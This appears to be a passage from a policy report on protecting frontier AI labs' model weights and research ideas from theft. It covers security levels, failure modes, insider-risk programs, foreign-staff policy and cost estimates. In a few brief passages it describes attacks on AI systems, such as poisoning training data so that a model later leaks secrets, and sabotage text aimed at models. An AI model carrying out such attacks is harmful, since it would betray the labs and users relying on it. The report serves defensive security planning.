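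IAPS found that there was no security standard specifically for AI data centers. The Task Force's draft now fills part of that gap. In July 2026, NIST also published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which compares the threats to these centers with their current protection and gives basic recommendations.

### How the measures fail

Security measures often fail because someone makes an exception. For example, a researcher might keep a copy of the weights to meet a deadline, or an engineer might connect a laptop to fix an outage. The table pairs common failures with checks that could expose them.

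| Measure | How it can fail | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Few central copies | A backup, test copy or training checkpoint stays outside the controlled storage | Regular searches of all storage for very large files, compared with a list of approved copies |
| Narrow interfaces | A debugging tool gets full access "temporarily" and keeps it | Permissions that expire, and a red team working from an ordinary researcher's account |
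| Two-person approval | Staff use an emergency override, or approve changes without reading them | An outside review of every override, and harmless bad changes that a reviewer should reject |
| Egress limit | Data leaves by a management network or another forgotten route | A test program inside the protected area that constantly tries to send data out |
| Confidential computing | One machine runs without it, or with outdated firmware | Attestation from every machine before it receives a key |
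| Isolated network | Someone connects an outside device during a repair | Frequent inspections, and an alarm for any new connection |
| Trusted hardware | Someone alters a chip or its firmware before delivery | Comparison with a known good copy, and physical inspection, though skilled tampering may escape both |

RAND's experts were especially worried about emergency access. Even in a well-protected system, a few people in the legal or operations departments may be able to obtain every encryption key, in case of a court order or a crisis. They may know less about security than the engineers, which makes them attractive targets. At SL5, RAND would abolish this access, so a lab that lost a key would permanently lose the data. Security would also come before keeping the service running, and nobody could connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to end an outage.

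Tests for leaks have to cover every route, because egress limits work only if they apply to all or almost all outgoing communication. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) makes the same point about devices that monitor traffic between AI chips and their users. At SL4, RAND would supplement the automatic test program with a team that starts inside the protected area and looks for creative ways out.

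Labs can also plant a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has reason to visit, and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens the file. Many of RAND's experts thought such traps ineffective. The traps cost little compared with the other measures, but a lab should not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nobody has broken in.

### What is ready and what still needs research

A lab can carry out the SL3 measures with existing technology, although restricting researchers' tools takes a lot of engineering. Other industries have used isolated storage, data diodes and slow outgoing connections for years. Confidential computing is available but incomplete. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists ranked adopting confidential computing fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, the tamper-proof module for weights eighth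 and formal verification ninth.

Some researchers have tried to protect weights in software instead, which would avoid the wait for better chips. One approach, used by *ArrowCloak*, disguises the weights before sending them to a chip that the owner does not trust. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke ArrowCloak in August. CloakLM scatters the weights around the chip's memory so that a stolen memory dump is hard to piece together. Jain and colleagues say that it makes theft harder without guaranteeing secrecy, and that an attacker who controls the operating system can defeat it.

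Brown and colleagues tested three further ideas. Training a model so that its weights compress less well made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder. Rearranging the weights at intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, failed against a thief who could convert the pieces to a common form, at least for individual layers. The third idea, a hidden watermark that records where and when the lab stored a copy, worked better. It survived further training and took a fraction of a second to add to a layer, though the researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark could show which data center a leaked copy came from, but it would not stop the theft, or help if an intelligence service kept the model to itself.

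Two other problems remain unsolved at SL5. Attackers may be able to combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks the weights, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Labs also need outside data to train their models, and nobody can yet reliably detect text or code designed to sabotage a model that reads it. Thiergart and colleagues would hold outside data in a separate area for screening, but admit that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

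## Protecting research ideas and guarding against insiders

The caps on outgoing data that protect a model's weights do little to protect research ideas. A training recipe may fit on one page, and even the limited server that RAND suggests for experiments on weights could let out more than 100 pages of plain text an hour.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a lab's algorithmic insights, six of which do not appear in RAND's 2024 catalog of ways to steal model weights. Five of the six involve watching, listening or talking: surveillance from outside, hidden devices inside, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and questioning former employees. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. The 20 specialists RAND consulted were most worried about theft through people, and thought even amateurs could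 learn secrets from former employees.

### RAND's five insight security levels

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for weights. They are cumulative, and each assumes that the lab has already protected its weights to a suitable level.

| Level | How the lab divides its research | Main rules for people, devices and buildings |
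|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No divisions, so anyone who can log in can read any team's work | Nondisclosure agreements that name research insights, intrusion detection on important computers |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted laptops, security training, approved chat apps, a fixed exit procedure |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and logged transfers | Screening of new hires, monitoring for unusual behavior, clear desks, no personal devices or USB drives |
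| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and two people to open the most sensitive material | Soundproof rooms, no Wi-Fi, searches at the exit, travel approval, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
| ISL5 | Staff in the top compartments work in only one, and the compartments occupy separate, isolated facilities | Government-cleared staff, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

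A lab can target different security levels for weights and insights. RAND gives the example of a lab at level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

The specialists largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. At the higher levels, those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproofing and radio shielding essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The specialists disagreed most sharply about whether protecting a lab's secrets justifies the lost productivity, though both sides accepted that strict rules slow work and weaker ones leave gaps. Only one of the 20 listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group was better placed to judge the threat than the harm to research.

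### Choosing which results to restrict

If a lab labels everything secret, its staff will soon ignore the labels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest considering how compact an insight is, how many people need it, where it is stored, whether outsiders can infer it from the product, how widely it applies and how long it will stay valuable. The case for restriction is strongest for a compact technique that works across many models and that rivals are unlikely to find soon. Records of failed experiments may also deserve protection, since a competitor could learn from them what not to try.

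Anthropic restricted research results in this way in November 2026. The independent evaluator METR had studied the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers.

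The reason is plausible, because even a chart can show a rival which line of work is producing results. But readers have to take METR's word for the estimate, and a lab could use the same argument to hide embarrassing results. Letting an outside evaluator see the full evidence, as Anthropic did, is a reasonable compromise if the evaluator can also say publicly when a redaction seems unjustified.

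### How finely to divide the work

Compartmentation means giving each person only the information their work requires. RAND illustrates it with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data.

- **No compartments:** A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.
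- **ISL2:** Her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary.
- **ISL3:** An authorized colleague writes the summary. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert, because these two compartments have never exchanged anything before.
- **ISL4:** Two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked.
- **ISL5:** She does not know who works on the recipe. A security officer checks the summary, and two people deliver it on a drive.

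From ISL2 upward, a thief who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets a summary instead of the recipe. But Dr. Chen also gets only the answer to her question, so she can't spot anything in the recipe that its inventors missed.

Finer divisions also create more boundaries to manage. Five compartments form 10 pairs that might need to exchange information, and 20 compartments form 190. A lab will usually do better with a few compartments around its most valuable techniques, each large enough for a whole team to talk freely, than with a separate compartment for every project.

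AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five unnamed people, reports that OpenAI took the opposite approach and kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The amount of code may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither all its code nor any model weights.

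### What compartments cost in discovery

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentation "the very heart of security" in his 1962 memoir. He also thought it made people more efficient by keeping them on their own tasks. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, argued that compartmentation had seriously delayed the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the bomb was designed, held regular talks where scientists could discuss one another's problems. Groves disliked the talks but tolerated them.

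Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, later described two cases in which secrecy did harm. Workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing enriched uranium dangerously because they did not know that water makes it much easier to start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to insist on explaining the physics to them. Feynman also supervised soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them the purpose, they finished nine problems in three months and suggested improvements.

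That is a ninefold increase, but other things also changed, including how the group organized its calculations. The Oak Ridge story is stronger evidence because the missing information led directly to the danger.

The spies at Los Alamos provide evidence that restricting access limits what an insider can leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with broad access, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist who saw only part of the work, could supply little more than rough sketches. Training explains part of the difference, but Greenglass also had much less information to give away.

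In a later experiment closer to the choice a lab faces, Boudreau and Lakhani ran a programming contest on a computational biology problem (*Open disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, 2015). Some contestants could see one another's solutions during the contest, and others only at the end. Early sharing helped people improve the best existing approaches but narrowed the range of approaches they tried. Teams kept separate within a lab may therefore explore more ideas but repeat more of one another's mistakes.

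None of this evidence measures how much compartments would hinder research at an AI lab. A lab could estimate this by introducing them for some teams before others and comparing how long similar experiments take and how often teams duplicate work.

### Rooms, devices, chat and code

Ideas are easiest to steal where people discuss them. At ISL3, RAND would have labs keep outsiders from seeing screens and whiteboards through windows. At ISL4, researchers would discuss the most sensitive work only in soundproof rooms and leave their phones outside. Even a silent camera is a risk. In 2014, researchers at MIT recovered understandable speech from high-speed video of a vibrating bag of chips.

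Intruders can also steal information just by looking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite tests at 46 companies in eight countries in which hired intruders saw sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. The exact figure warrants some caution because the study was sponsored by 3M, which sells privacy screens, but the screens cost so little that they are probably worth using anyway.

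A lab can start securing its chat by banning sensitive research from personal messaging apps and moving it out of company-wide channels. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI once kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, but the company and one of the sources said it has since restricted access to sensitive work. At ISL3, systems would also tag sensitive files and block copying to unapproved places. These controls would help against file transfers like Linwei Ding's at Google only if they also covered text pasted into a new document.

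An internal AI assistant that can read the whole codebase may undo these protections by answering questions from someone who has no permission to see the answers. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged with hiding a recorder at OpenAI, used such a tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A lab should give the assistant only the permissions of the person asking. At ISL4, RAND would also ban coding assistants that send data to an outside company.

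A lab can trace leaks with a canary trap, which means giving each recipient a slightly different version of a document. If one version appears elsewhere, the lab knows whose copy it was. The differences must be harmless, or a researcher may waste an expensive training run on a false setting.

### When researchers leave for a rival

Departing staff take their general skills with them, and a lab cannot legally stop that. California, where most US frontier labs are based, voids almost all agreements that bar someone from joining a competitor. The lab can still sue a former employee for using its trade secrets, but the case is much harder to prove if the employee remembered the secrets rather than copied them.

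Under RAND's exit procedure, which begins at ISL2, the lab promptly cuts off a departing employee's access, takes back devices, has the employee confirm that no company data remains in personal accounts, and reminds them of their continuing obligations. The lab should also check what the employee downloaded before resigning. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused a former engineer, Anthony Levandowski, of downloading more than 14,000 files in December 2015, weeks before he left to found a competitor that Uber bought. He later pleaded guilty to stealing a different file, an internal project update that he took in January 2016, and a review that began on his last day would have been too late to stop him.

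Some employers also keep researchers who resign on paid leave for a few months, without access to new work, so that their knowledge becomes less current before they leave. A few months is a long time in AI research, but in California a lab cannot force someone to stay that long, so it has to make the offer attractive. RAND calls for similar cooling-off periods at ISL5, where appropriate, when someone moves between the most sensitive compartments.

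### What an employer may ask

A private US employer can verify a candidate's identity, degrees and past jobs, and check that the person who turns up is the one it interviewed. If it hires a company to run a background check, federal law requires it to get the candidate's written consent first and to give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. California employers generally have to make a conditional offer before asking about criminal convictions. They may use credit reports for only a few kinds of job, including some with access to trade secrets.

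An employer can also ask about outside jobs, investments and payments from foreign governments. Asking everyone in similar roles the same questions is legally safer, since questioning only Chinese or Iranian candidates could lead to a claim of national-origin discrimination. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that some security officers recommend financial checks and even lie detectors. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors on job applicants, with a narrow exception for existing employees reasonably suspected in a theft investigation. The scientific evidence that these tests work is also weak.

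A government clearance goes much further than a lab's own screening. Lying on the application is a crime, and investigators can consult government records that no employer can see. Officials resolve doubts in favor of national security, and courts rarely second-guess them. A lab can't simply obtain clearances for its whole staff, because the government must need each person to have access to classified information. The lab has to treat its own screening as weaker than a clearance, and even some cleared people have spied.

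### Monitoring without accusing everyone

People's loyalties, debts and relationships change after they are hired. At ISL3, a lab would therefore use software that learns each employee's usual behavior and reports sudden changes, such as a burst of downloads or visits to unfamiliar projects.

Google has used such a system, called Facade, since 2018, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). In a 2024 paper, Google's engineers reported a false alarm rate as low as 0.0003 percent (three per million) for single actions. Ding nevertheless copied Google's files for about a year while Facade was running. The reason is not in the public record, but he worked on related systems, so opening the documents may have looked normal.

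Because spies are rare, even accurate monitoring can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that five of a lab's 5,000 employees work for a foreign state, and its monitoring flags four of them along with 1 percent of everyone else. The lab would have about 54 suspects, of whom 50 would be innocent. An alert should therefore lead to a quiet check of the records before anyone confronts the employee. The lab should also tell staff what it monitors, keep personal data from their managers, and give people a way to challenge a wrong conclusion.

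### Foreign contacts and threatened families

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says that a recruiter rarely starts by asking for secrets. He warns about relationships that move unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*).

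RAND does not call for reporting personal relationships that could lead to conflicts or coercion until ISL4. A lab can start earlier with a narrower rule that staff tell the security team about unexplained offers of money, contacts with foreign officials, and anyone who keeps asking about confidential work. Staff will report more if most reports end with a thank-you and the lab doesn't ask about every foreign friend. The rule has to cover executives too. O'Neill notes that by the time a security officer raises concerns, an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen, so someone on the board should be able to step in.

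Some employees face threats instead of offers. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic has warned investors that state-backed actors could pressure its staff. States do use relatives to apply such pressure. In 2018 Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur journalist working for Radio Free Asia in Washington, said that Chinese authorities had detained about two dozen of her relatives because of her reporting.

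An employee whose parents have been visited by a foreign state's police as a form of pressure needs to know that asking for help won't end their career. The lab can name a contact outside the disciplinary process, pay for an independent lawyer and help the employee approach the FBI, which takes reports of such threats. It may also be able to help relatives move. The lab and the employee can agree on a temporary transfer away from the most sensitive work, at the same pay, so that the employee can truthfully say they no longer have access. If the lab treats the first request for help as proof of disloyalty, the next person who is threatened will stay silent.

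### What the labs do now

The largest labs have recently hired more specialists in this work. Ma cites figures from the data company Revelio Labs on counterintelligence hires.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Huxiu reports that in early 2024 OpenAI advertised for insider-risk investigators with three years' experience. It now wants senior investigators with eight years' experience and a US security clearance.

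Constantin, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. It also uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. The Korea Daily, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that AI labs have staff wipe whiteboards and use privacy screens on public transport, and that OpenAI's training covers romantic entrapment by foreign agents.

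Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, in which they watch for threats among its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Roy Blunt, a former senator. Anthropic employees need a colleague's authorization to access core datasets. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

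These steps resemble parts of ISL3 and ISL4, but no lab has published enough detail for outsiders to assign it a level. Most of the details come from unnamed people or the companies themselves. An advisory council has little effect on file access. OpenAI's reported decision in August to move a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure is a better sign, because it slows other work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

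### The dispute over foreign staff

People who want to limit foreign nationals' access point out that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Someone with family in an authoritarian country may also be easier to coerce, however loyal they are. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited the law to argue for keeping Chinese nationals out of US government laboratories, according to IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026). Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits to those laboratories in fiscal year 2025, but that figure measures only the opportunities for theft.

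At ISL5, RAND would limit certain insights to people cleared by one country, such as cleared US persons. A lab could not simply adopt that rule for ordinary jobs. Federal law bars most employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Temporary visa holders have less protection against citizenship rules, but the ban on national-origin discrimination covers them too.

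US labs would also lose much of their talent under a ban. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 and found that 38 percent of the top researchers working in the United States had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship.

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that to comply it would have to switch the models off for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 after a review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

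Wrongful suspicion does lasting damage. In 1999 the US government charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, after an investigation into whether China had stolen a warhead design. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and dropped 58 of the counts when he pleaded guilty to one. The judge apologized to him and said the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation". Lee had copied secret weapons code onto portable tapes, so the laboratory had good reason to investigate him. But officials treated this security violation as evidence of spying for China, and they could not show that he had spied.

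The China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022, repeated the problem on a larger scale. In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and 148 defendants. Of the defendants, 88 percent were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many others concerned undeclared ties to Chinese institutions, and several of these failed. The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants were abroad, where US police could not arrest them, and the program also had successes, such as the conviction of the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun. The department ended the program after concluding that it had created a harmful impression of bias, although the department's review found no evidence that prejudice had driven the prosecutions.

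In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities and found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, driving scientists out can help a rival more than a spy could. The United States pushed out the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in 1955 after accusing him of communist sympathies, and he went on to lead China's missile program.

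Citizenship is also a poor filter. Dongfan Chung, who spied on Boeing for China, was a US citizen. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence, was born to American parents, and Peter Williams, who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, came from a close US ally. The risk of coercion is a stronger argument for restricting foreign nationals, but that risk depends on a person's circumstances, and many citizens with relatives abroad face it too. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues for vetting based on risk instead of exclusion. A lab can do this by setting the same rules for everyone with the same access and restricting nationality only on the few projects where the government requires it.

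## What the protection would cost

There appears to be no itemized public estimate of what SL4 or SL5, the security levels meant to stop states, would cost a whole AI lab. A lab can build a rough budget from what defense contractors, banks and software companies have published about their own costs. It must also count the computing and research time that security uses up, which isn't billed but may be the largest cost.

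### What contractors pay

The most detailed public cost estimates are the Pentagon's for CMMC, its program for checking contractors' network security. The Pentagon published them, in 2023 dollars, with the program's final rules in the Federal Register (2024).

| Item | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 certification, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 protections, one-time cost | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
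| Level 3 protections, yearly upkeep | $490,000 | $4.12 million |
| Level 3 assessment, over three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |
| Everything above, over three years | $4.3 million | $33.6 million |

Level 2 looks cheap because the Pentagon's estimate covers only the cost of the assessment, not of the 110 protections being assessed. The Pentagon assumed that contractors had those in place by the end of 2017, as their contracts required, and that they would pass on the first attempt. For a larger firm, nearly half the estimate is the fee for outside assessors, who charge about $260 an hour. The Small Business Administration's estimate for one small firm, up to about $593,800, is nearly six times the Pentagon's, perhaps partly because the two agencies counted different things.

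The Level 3 estimate is more useful to a lab because it includes the cost of the 24 extra protections themselves. Pentagon specialists made the estimate before the program had certified anyone, so it could be far too low. But even if the one-time cost were ten times the estimate, it would be $211 million, or about 1 percent of a lab's $20 billion annual computing budget. A frontier lab can afford rules that could ruin a machine shop, although CMMC Level 3 covers only part of SL3.

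The official figures for classified work are cruder. The National Archives' *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities* put industry's cost at $1.5 billion a year, based on a sample of companies that volunteered. FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) gives the same figure for fiscal year 2017. Over the same period, the government's cost rose from $7.7 billion to more than $18.3 billion. Industry's costs may have stayed flat, but a sample of volunteers could easily miss an increase.

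The 2017 figure may also be the last one published for industry. The contents page of the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists an analysis of spending by government agencies but none for industry. $1.5 billion divided among roughly 12,500 cleared facilities is about $120,000 each. That average combines small consultancies with aircraft factories, so it is a poor guide to what a lab would pay.

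### Clearances and secure rooms

In fiscal year 2018, the government charged agencies about $5,600 for a Top Secret investigation and about $430 for a Secret one. The Pentagon pays for investigations of contractors' staff, so contractors do not pay these fees directly. Total spending is a poor guide to the current price. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on investigations in fiscal 2021, $300 million in 2023 and more than $983 million in 2024, and ClearanceJobs suggests they may be using different accounting methods.

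Waiting for a clearance costs much more than the investigation. In late 2024 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, and a Secret clearance took four to five months. If a researcher who costs $1 million a year had nothing useful to do for eight months, the lab would lose about $670,000, more than a hundred times the price of the investigation. A lab can avoid most of this loss by giving new staff less sensitive work while they wait.

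The price of a SCIF, a room built to the US intelligence standard, varies with its size and the building around it. For budgeting, a lab might assume $1,000 a square foot, compared with $250 for fitting out an ordinary office. At those prices, 50,000 square feet of secure space would cost $37.5 million more than the same area of ordinary offices. Spread over ten years, that would be less than $4 million a year, so even a large error in the assumed price would hardly matter.

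Staffing the rooms may cost more than building them. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 requires at least two people with the highest internal clearance in the protected areas at all times. Filling one position around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness, so each area needs about ten. An employee with that clearance must also escort every visitor and repair technician who lacks it. The draft requires a response to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material, so guards have to be close by.

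### What Microsoft and the banks spend

Microsoft says its security overhaul took the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, but it doesn't give a dollar figure. Assuming each engineer cost $300,000 a year, the work would have cost about $9.4 billion. Some of those engineers would presumably have worked on security anyway, so the extra cost was lower. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees at the time, so the effort was equivalent to about 15% of its workforce. At a 5,000-person lab, that share would be about 750 people.

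Large banks offer a better guide to routine spending. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders in April 2019 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 employees working on it. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, said in June 2021 that his bank spent more than $1 billion a year. Both figures are several years old, but they show that a company can spend this much every year and remain very profitable.

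Banks have a strong motive to spend on security because they usually have to replace stolen money. A lab still has its own copy of a stolen model, so its motive may be weaker.

### Published figures for SL4 and SL5

The best-known figure for SL5 comes from Nevo, whose proposed national program would end with full-scale secure data centers costing "tens of billions" of dollars. This figure covers the data centers themselves as well as their security, and the proposal does not break it down. A large ordinary AI data center also costs tens of billions once it is full of chips. Labs need to know how much more a secure one would cost, but the proposal does not give that difference.

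The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that closing the security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. It says some improvements would be fairly quick, while others, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would take years. There is no widely cited estimate of the total cost of SL4.

### Building security in or adding it later

IAPS argues that building security features into a data center from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding them after it is finished, and is sometimes the only way to include them. A builder can put metal shielding inside a wall before closing it, but adding it later means reopening the wall and moving the equipment behind it. The IAPS summary gives no figure for the saving.

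A lab also has to shut down its chips during the upgrades. If a cluster costs $5 billion a year to own and run, closing it for a month wastes about $417 million. Replacing encryption devices or cables may require only a brief shutdown, but a lab that has to rebuild the rooms could lose more in idle chips than it spends on construction.

Security can also be expensive in a new building if it delays the opening. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, published in June 2026, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over the center's life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. If the loss grows in proportion to the site's size and the length of the delay, opening a one-gigawatt site three months late would cost about $1.25 billion. A lab should therefore settle the security design before construction starts and order early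 any items that take a long time to arrive, such as shielded doors and encryption devices.

### What confidential computing does to output

Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them, but the extra encryption takes time. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this slowdown on a single machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips by running the same jobs with the protection on and off.

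| Work | Effect of turning the protection on |
|---|---|
| Serving a model on four or eight chips, well configured | 1.5 to 3 percent less output |
| The same model on eight chips, with short answers | 14 percent less output |
| Serving a small model on one chip, with unmodified software | 34 to 39 percent less output |
| Training in the common 16-bit number format | 13 percent more time |
| Training in an 8-bit format | 24 percent more time |

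One of the two main causes of the slowdown is that encryption adds about 12 millionths of a second to each small command the machine's main processor sends to the AI chip. In one test program, each step needed about 180 commands and took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When the software bundled the commands, the step took only 4 percent longer. Better software can therefore avoid much of the slowdown in serving models, although the popular serving programs do not yet include all the necessary changes.

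The second cause is encrypting traffic between chips, which slowed those links by roughly 10 to 18 percent. Training keeps the links busy, so bundling commands does not help much there.

These figures probably understate the overhead of training a frontier model, which uses thousands of chips in many machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. The protection blocks the direct route from a network card to a chip's memory, so data must take a slower path. It also turns off the tools engineers use to time operations inside a chip, which makes other inefficiencies harder to find. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits if customers believe the overhead is low, but they reported the bad results along with the good ones.

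### Idle computers, slower research and late releases

A lab that spends $20 billion a year on computing spends about $55 million a day, whether or not the computers are in use. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an intruder and recovering. If this lab stopped all its computers for four days, the time QinetiQ gave its first investigator, it would lose about $220 million. Executives will be tempted to keep the computers running and hope the intruder has gone, so the board should decide in advance who can order a stop.

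Everyday delays each cost less but occur all year. A researcher may wait for a second person to approve a code change, or for a technician to carry a drive into an isolated building. If 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year lost half an hour of every eight-hour day, the lab would waste about $63 million a year in pay. The loss is much larger if a cluster stands idle while they wait. Labs can reduce these losses by keeping a queue of approved jobs ready to run and by having enough reviewers at night and on weekends.

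Security can also reduce a lab's lead. If better techniques keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, a lab that permanently loses 5 percent of its computing falls about 18 days behind where it would have been and stays that far behind. If security rules slow the discovery of new techniques by 5 percent, the lab falls another 18 days behind every year. Losing computing power therefore does less harm over time than rules that keep researchers from learning from one another. Nobody has measured how much the stricter security levels would slow discovery at a frontier lab.

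Security work can also cost a lab money by delaying releases. If a new model would add $6 billion a year to the lab's gross profit, each week of delay would cost about $115 million. The lab would not recover that money if the next model replaced it on schedule, because the delayed model would be in use for less time. Security work that runs alongside a model's other tests need not add any delay, but a review that starts after everything else is finished will.

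### An illustrative budget

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and spends $20 billion a year on computing, half on serving customers and half on training and research. The budget below covers a year in which the lab is improving its security. The quantities are assumptions, chosen to show what matters most.

| Yearly cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff, with their tools and outside testers | $125 million | $300 million | $750 million |
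| Engineers rebuilding internal systems | $100 million | $300 million | $750 million |
| Screening employees | $1 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Secure rooms, beyond the cost of ordinary offices | $2 million | $4 million | $15 million |
| Protected data centers and equipment | $100 million | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Lost useful output from computers | $200 million | $1 billion | $3 billion |
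| **Total** | **$0.5 billion** | **$2.0 billion** | **$5.5 billion** |

The low, middle and high cases include 250, 600 and 1,500 security staff, at $500,000 each including tools and testing. The engineers cost $1 million each, and the high case includes 750 of them, about the same share of staff as in Microsoft's overhaul. The secure rooms range from 20,000 to 200,000 square feet, with the cost spread over ten years. The data center costs, the least certain of the direct costs, add 0.5, 2 and 5 percent to the computing budget in the three cases.

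Useful output falls by 1 percent in the low case, 5 percent in the middle case and 15 percent in the high case. In the middle case, confidential computing takes 2 percent of serving capacity, or $200 million, and adds 12 percent to the cost of the most sensitive third of training, or about $400 million. Idle machines and delayed experiments account for the remaining $400 million. In the high case, the lab uses confidential computing for all its training, and idle machines and delays alone cost $1.4 billion. The table excludes the cost of late releases, so a lab that delayed its models for security reasons would pay more.

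Lost output affects the total far more than any other item. Changing it from its low to its high figure, with every other item at its middle figure, raises the total from $1.2 billion to $4.0 billion. The same change raises the total by $0.9 billion for the data centers and by $13 million for the secure rooms. A lab that lost 35 percent of its serving output because it configured its serving software badly would waste $3.5 billion, which is more than the high figure for all lost output.

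A lab should therefore spend generously on guards, locks and engineers if that keeps its computers busy. In this example, hiring 100 more engineers to speed up the security software would cost $100 million a year and would pay for itself by recovering half a percent of output.

### Comparing the cost with the loss avoided

Suppose a theft would cost the lab $10 billion, and the middle level of protection cuts the yearly chance of one from 20 percent to 5 percent. The expected yearly loss falls from $2 billion to $500 million, so the protection is worth $1.5 billion a year. It costs $2.0 billion, so it is a poor investment for this lab. The protection would break even if the lab could hold lost output to about 2.4 percent instead of 5.

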